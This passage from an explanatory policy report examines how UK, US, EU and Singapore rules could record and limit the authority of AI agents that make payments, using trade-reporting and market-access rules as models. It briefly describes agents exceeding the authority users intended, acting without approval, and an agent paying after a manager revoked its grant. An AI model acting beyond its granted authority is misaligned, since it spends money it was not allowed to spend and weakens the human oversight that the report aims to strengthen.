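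The review recommends that the FCA consider minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. These would include verifiable mandates with a scope, limits and a way to revoke them, and standards for how firms show what an agent did. Its preferred way to introduce them is through open finance, the FCA's programme for letting customers share their financial data between firms. Mills concedes that agents may become widespread before this is done. The conditions also wouldn't cover a company that lets its own software pay suppliers, because the company isn't a consumer.

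### What the FCA has published since

The FCA responded to the review on 19 October 2026 with examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and stresses that they create no new requirements. Some are still useful to an auditor. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents and warns that human review can give a false sense of comfort. The National Law Review reports that the FCA also found firms that relied on vendors' assurances without testing them, and one that had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired.

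On the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the regulator would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a "trusted framework" for agents in finance, covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA did not explain how this would work, and suggests that it might endorse an industry standard. The list fits the authority question well. None of the four topics covers whether an agent's information is up to date, although Mills treats timely and traceable data as a foundation.

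According to Legal 500, Rusu also confirmed that existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss might be a payment that the bank stopped because the account number had changed since the approval. Such reports would be valuable to a regulator, but a firm without a second writer will notice fewer incidents and so report fewer.

In November the FCA covered agents in more detail in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if somebody else supplied the agent. Firms should also prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. They should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent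 may do, and consider whether to accept its payments. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits.

The part about customers could matter most to an auditor. If, before accepting an agent's instruction, the company's bank asked what the agent was allowed to do and kept the answer, the bank would hold a record of the agent's authority that the company's staff could not edit. Most banks would currently see only a valid login. The FCA asks firms to consider these questions but does not say what they must store.

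The Payment Services Regulations 2017, which are older and binding, already distinguish a login from authority. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded. A record that a payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Consumers get this protection automatically, but a company larger than a micro-enterprise can waive it in its contract with the bank. A finance director who is about to give an agent access to the company's account should check whether the company has done so.

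### The United States

The US Securities Exchange Act comes close to explicitly requiring an answer to the first question. It requires companies with publicly traded securities to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". They must also keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Such controls are supposed to prevent, for example, an agent from paying invoices under authority granted by someone who had no power to grant it. But reasonable assurance is a standard for a system of controls, so a single bad payment would not normally breach it. Most private companies are also outside the rule.

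Banks are supervised more closely but have less specific guidance. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies issued guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or misused, but it excludes agentic AI. Banks' use of agents is still subject to supervision, because a bank must run its business safely and examiners can look into all its affairs. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can also examine certain services that outside suppliers perform for the bank. An examiner may therefore be able to see a vendor's log that the bank's own auditors would need a contract to see. But examiners have no text that tells the bank in advance which fields that log should have.

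The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has been more direct. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority the user intended and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. The report creates no new duties, but it suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and where to keep a person involved.

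The binding rules for brokers are older and do not mention agents. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker that keeps required records electronically must either store them so that nobody can alter them or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the original. This protects the integrity of records that a broker has to keep, so if no rule requires a record of the authority granted to an agent, there may be no record to protect.

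The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes technical standards, has begun to work on that missing record. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing a project on the identity and authorisation of software agents. It asked industry, among other things, how to make logs of an agent's actions tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a human's authorisation. Those are the right questions to ask about the £48,000 payment. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private firms, though regulators and large customers often adopt it later.

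### Singapore

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents is also voluntary, but it is more specific than most of the binding texts. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that the organisation record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to authorise an agent to do anything they may not do themselves, and the organisation should record these delegations clearly.

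This is nearly the same as the fifth condition for valid authorisation. If the invented company had followed it, the accounts-payable manager with a £20,000 limit could not have given the agent a £50,000 limit, or at least a record would have shown that she did. The framework also asks organisations to decide where a person must approve an action and to check over time whether that oversight still works.

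No rule requires companies to do any of this. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines for financial firms on AI risk, including the risk from agents. Such guidelines are not legally binding either, but the authority can take a firm's compliance into account when it assesses how well the firm manages risk.

### What securities trading already records

Securities regulators have had to oversee software that acts by itself for much longer. In the EU, investment firms must report each trade in a wide range of financial instruments to a regulator by the end of the next working day. Since January 2018, the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation has required these reports to identify the person or algorithm in the firm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. The UK kept the system after it left the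 EU.

The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590, deal with some of the problems that agents also raise. A firm must give each algorithm a unique code, use it consistently and never reassign it to another algorithm. If a person and an algorithm both played a part, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible using criteria it set beforehand, so it can't wait for a loss and then choose which to blame.

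| In the trade report | Equivalent for the £48,000 payment | What the equivalent would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The client, by a standard code | The company | Whether the money was the company's to spend |
| Who or what made the decision | Osei or the agent | Whether either had a valid grant |
| Who or what executed it | The agent | Whether anybody had revoked its authority |
| Instrument, price, quantity and time | Payee, account, amount and time | Whether the account number was current |

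Even a perfect report of this kind would leave the auditor's two main questions unanswered. But it would show immediately whether a person or the agent made the payment, which the auditor can't tell when the agent uses a borrowed login.

A regulator can also compare the firm's reports with the trading venue's own record of every order, which the venue keeps for at least five years and which includes the codes for the person or algorithm. Firms must regularly check their own trading records against samples of the data that the regulator received, much as the auditor in the October example matched the harness's log with the bank's ledger.

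They had good reason to check. In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS £27.6 million for about 136 million reporting failures under the earlier version of these rules, and Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for about 220 million. The failures at each firm had continued for more than nine years. Prescribing a record in law does not guarantee that the record is right, but in these cases it gave the regulator a clear breach to punish and a standard for correcting the data.

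Standard records also make it practical to supervise firms that no human team could watch closely. The FCA is developing an AI agent to help it supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their trades, according to The Paypers. Nobody could build a similar tool to supervise companies' payment agents today, because companies don't have to record the authority they grant in a standard way.

### Limits before the trade

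The United States also has a preventive rule, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't rely on a customer's software to do them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

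The SEC brought its first case under the rule against the broker Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had controls on individual orders but none that reliably stopped their total from exceeding the firm's capital, and fined it $12 million. An AI agent that may pay £50,000 per invoice but has no daily limit has the same fault. The rule had been in force for a year and did not prevent the loss, but it allowed the SEC to point to a missing control without having to prove that anybody at Knight had been dishonest.

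Agents' actions differ from share trades in several ways. A share trade takes place between licensed firms, usually on a venue that keeps records for its own reasons, and everyone uses the same code for the same share. When an agent edits a contract or sends an email, there may be no counterpart who records anything. Securities regulators also know what counts as a trade, whereas somebody would have to decide which of an agent's thousands of steps should be reported. And the code assigned to a trading algorithm identifies a program that its owner can usually inspect and freeze, while a company's agent might keep the same identifier even after the developer of its model changes how it behaves.

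Payments are the agent actions most like trades, because they have standard account numbers, an amount, a time and a bank on the other side. This makes them the best candidates for this kind of reporting.

### Should regulators prescribe the records?

The EU's trade reports reflect the view that regulators should tell firms exactly what to record. The FCA's good-practice examples reflect a different view, that regulators should hold firms responsible for the result and let them work out what evidence they need.

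The FCA prefers the second for AI. In June its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the technology was evolving faster than traditional regulation, and in October he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI for now. There is a serious argument for this approach. Had the FCA fixed the contents of a log in 2023, it would probably have asked for prompts and replies, and firms would now be storing those but not tool calls and grants. Each field added to a detailed rule also costs more than it seems to at the time. In November 2025 the FCA proposed to cut its trade reports from 65 fields to 52, partly to save firms money.

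Firms that responded to the Mills Review wanted to keep the present system but also wanted to know how it applies to agents. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from an industry lobby group, reports that some members would welcome worked examples, while others want any clarification to address only problems that are clearly defined and supported by evidence.

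Judging by outcomes can miss unauthorised payments that do no harm. Payment 1932 in the October audit harmed nobody, but the agent made it after a manager had revoked its grant. A regulator that waited for harm would have learned of the broken control only when the agent paid somebody it shouldn't have, and might then have found that nobody had ever kept a record of revocations.

Firms also have little reason to keep evidence that could be used against them. A duty to achieve good results works best when a regulator can tell afterwards whether the firm achieved them. With AI agents, that depends on records designed beforehand, which is the strongest argument for prescribing at least some of those records.

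It is strongest where one firm has to read another's records. A company can keep its internal logs in any format its auditor understands, but a bank checking whether a customer's agent has authority needs a mandate in a form it recognises and a way to tell whether it has been revoked. Mills finds that the payments industry and the makers of corporate identity software are building incompatible systems for this, so the rules on revoking an agent's authority differ by platform. The review expects banks to ask a human to confirm every step unless liability is clearly allocated. That would bring back the long runs of routine prompts that people approve without reading. Liang (2026) reports in *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants clearer rules on digital verification as agents spread.

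The FCA is more open to detailed rules than its statements about AI suggest. Its client money rules already require firms to compare their own records with the bank's, because it decided long ago that a general duty to look after other people's money was not enough. The Bank of England has raised the possibility of a regulatory framework for autonomous agents, with kill switches to protect markets, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

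The AI Act's approach to most high-risk systems seems the least useful for this purpose, because it requires logging but, outside biometric identification, does not specify what the logs must show. A better rule might specify the questions a firm must be able to answer and let the firm choose the format. For any agent payment above a certain size, the firm would have to show within a week, from records that the agent's operators cannot edit, who granted the authority, that it was still in force, and which version of the payee's details the agent used. Failure to do so would itself be a breach.

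Small firms would need time and simple software to comply, and somebody would still have to set the threshold. A threshold of £50,000 would exclude the £48,000 payment, even though it would look reasonable in a consultation paper.
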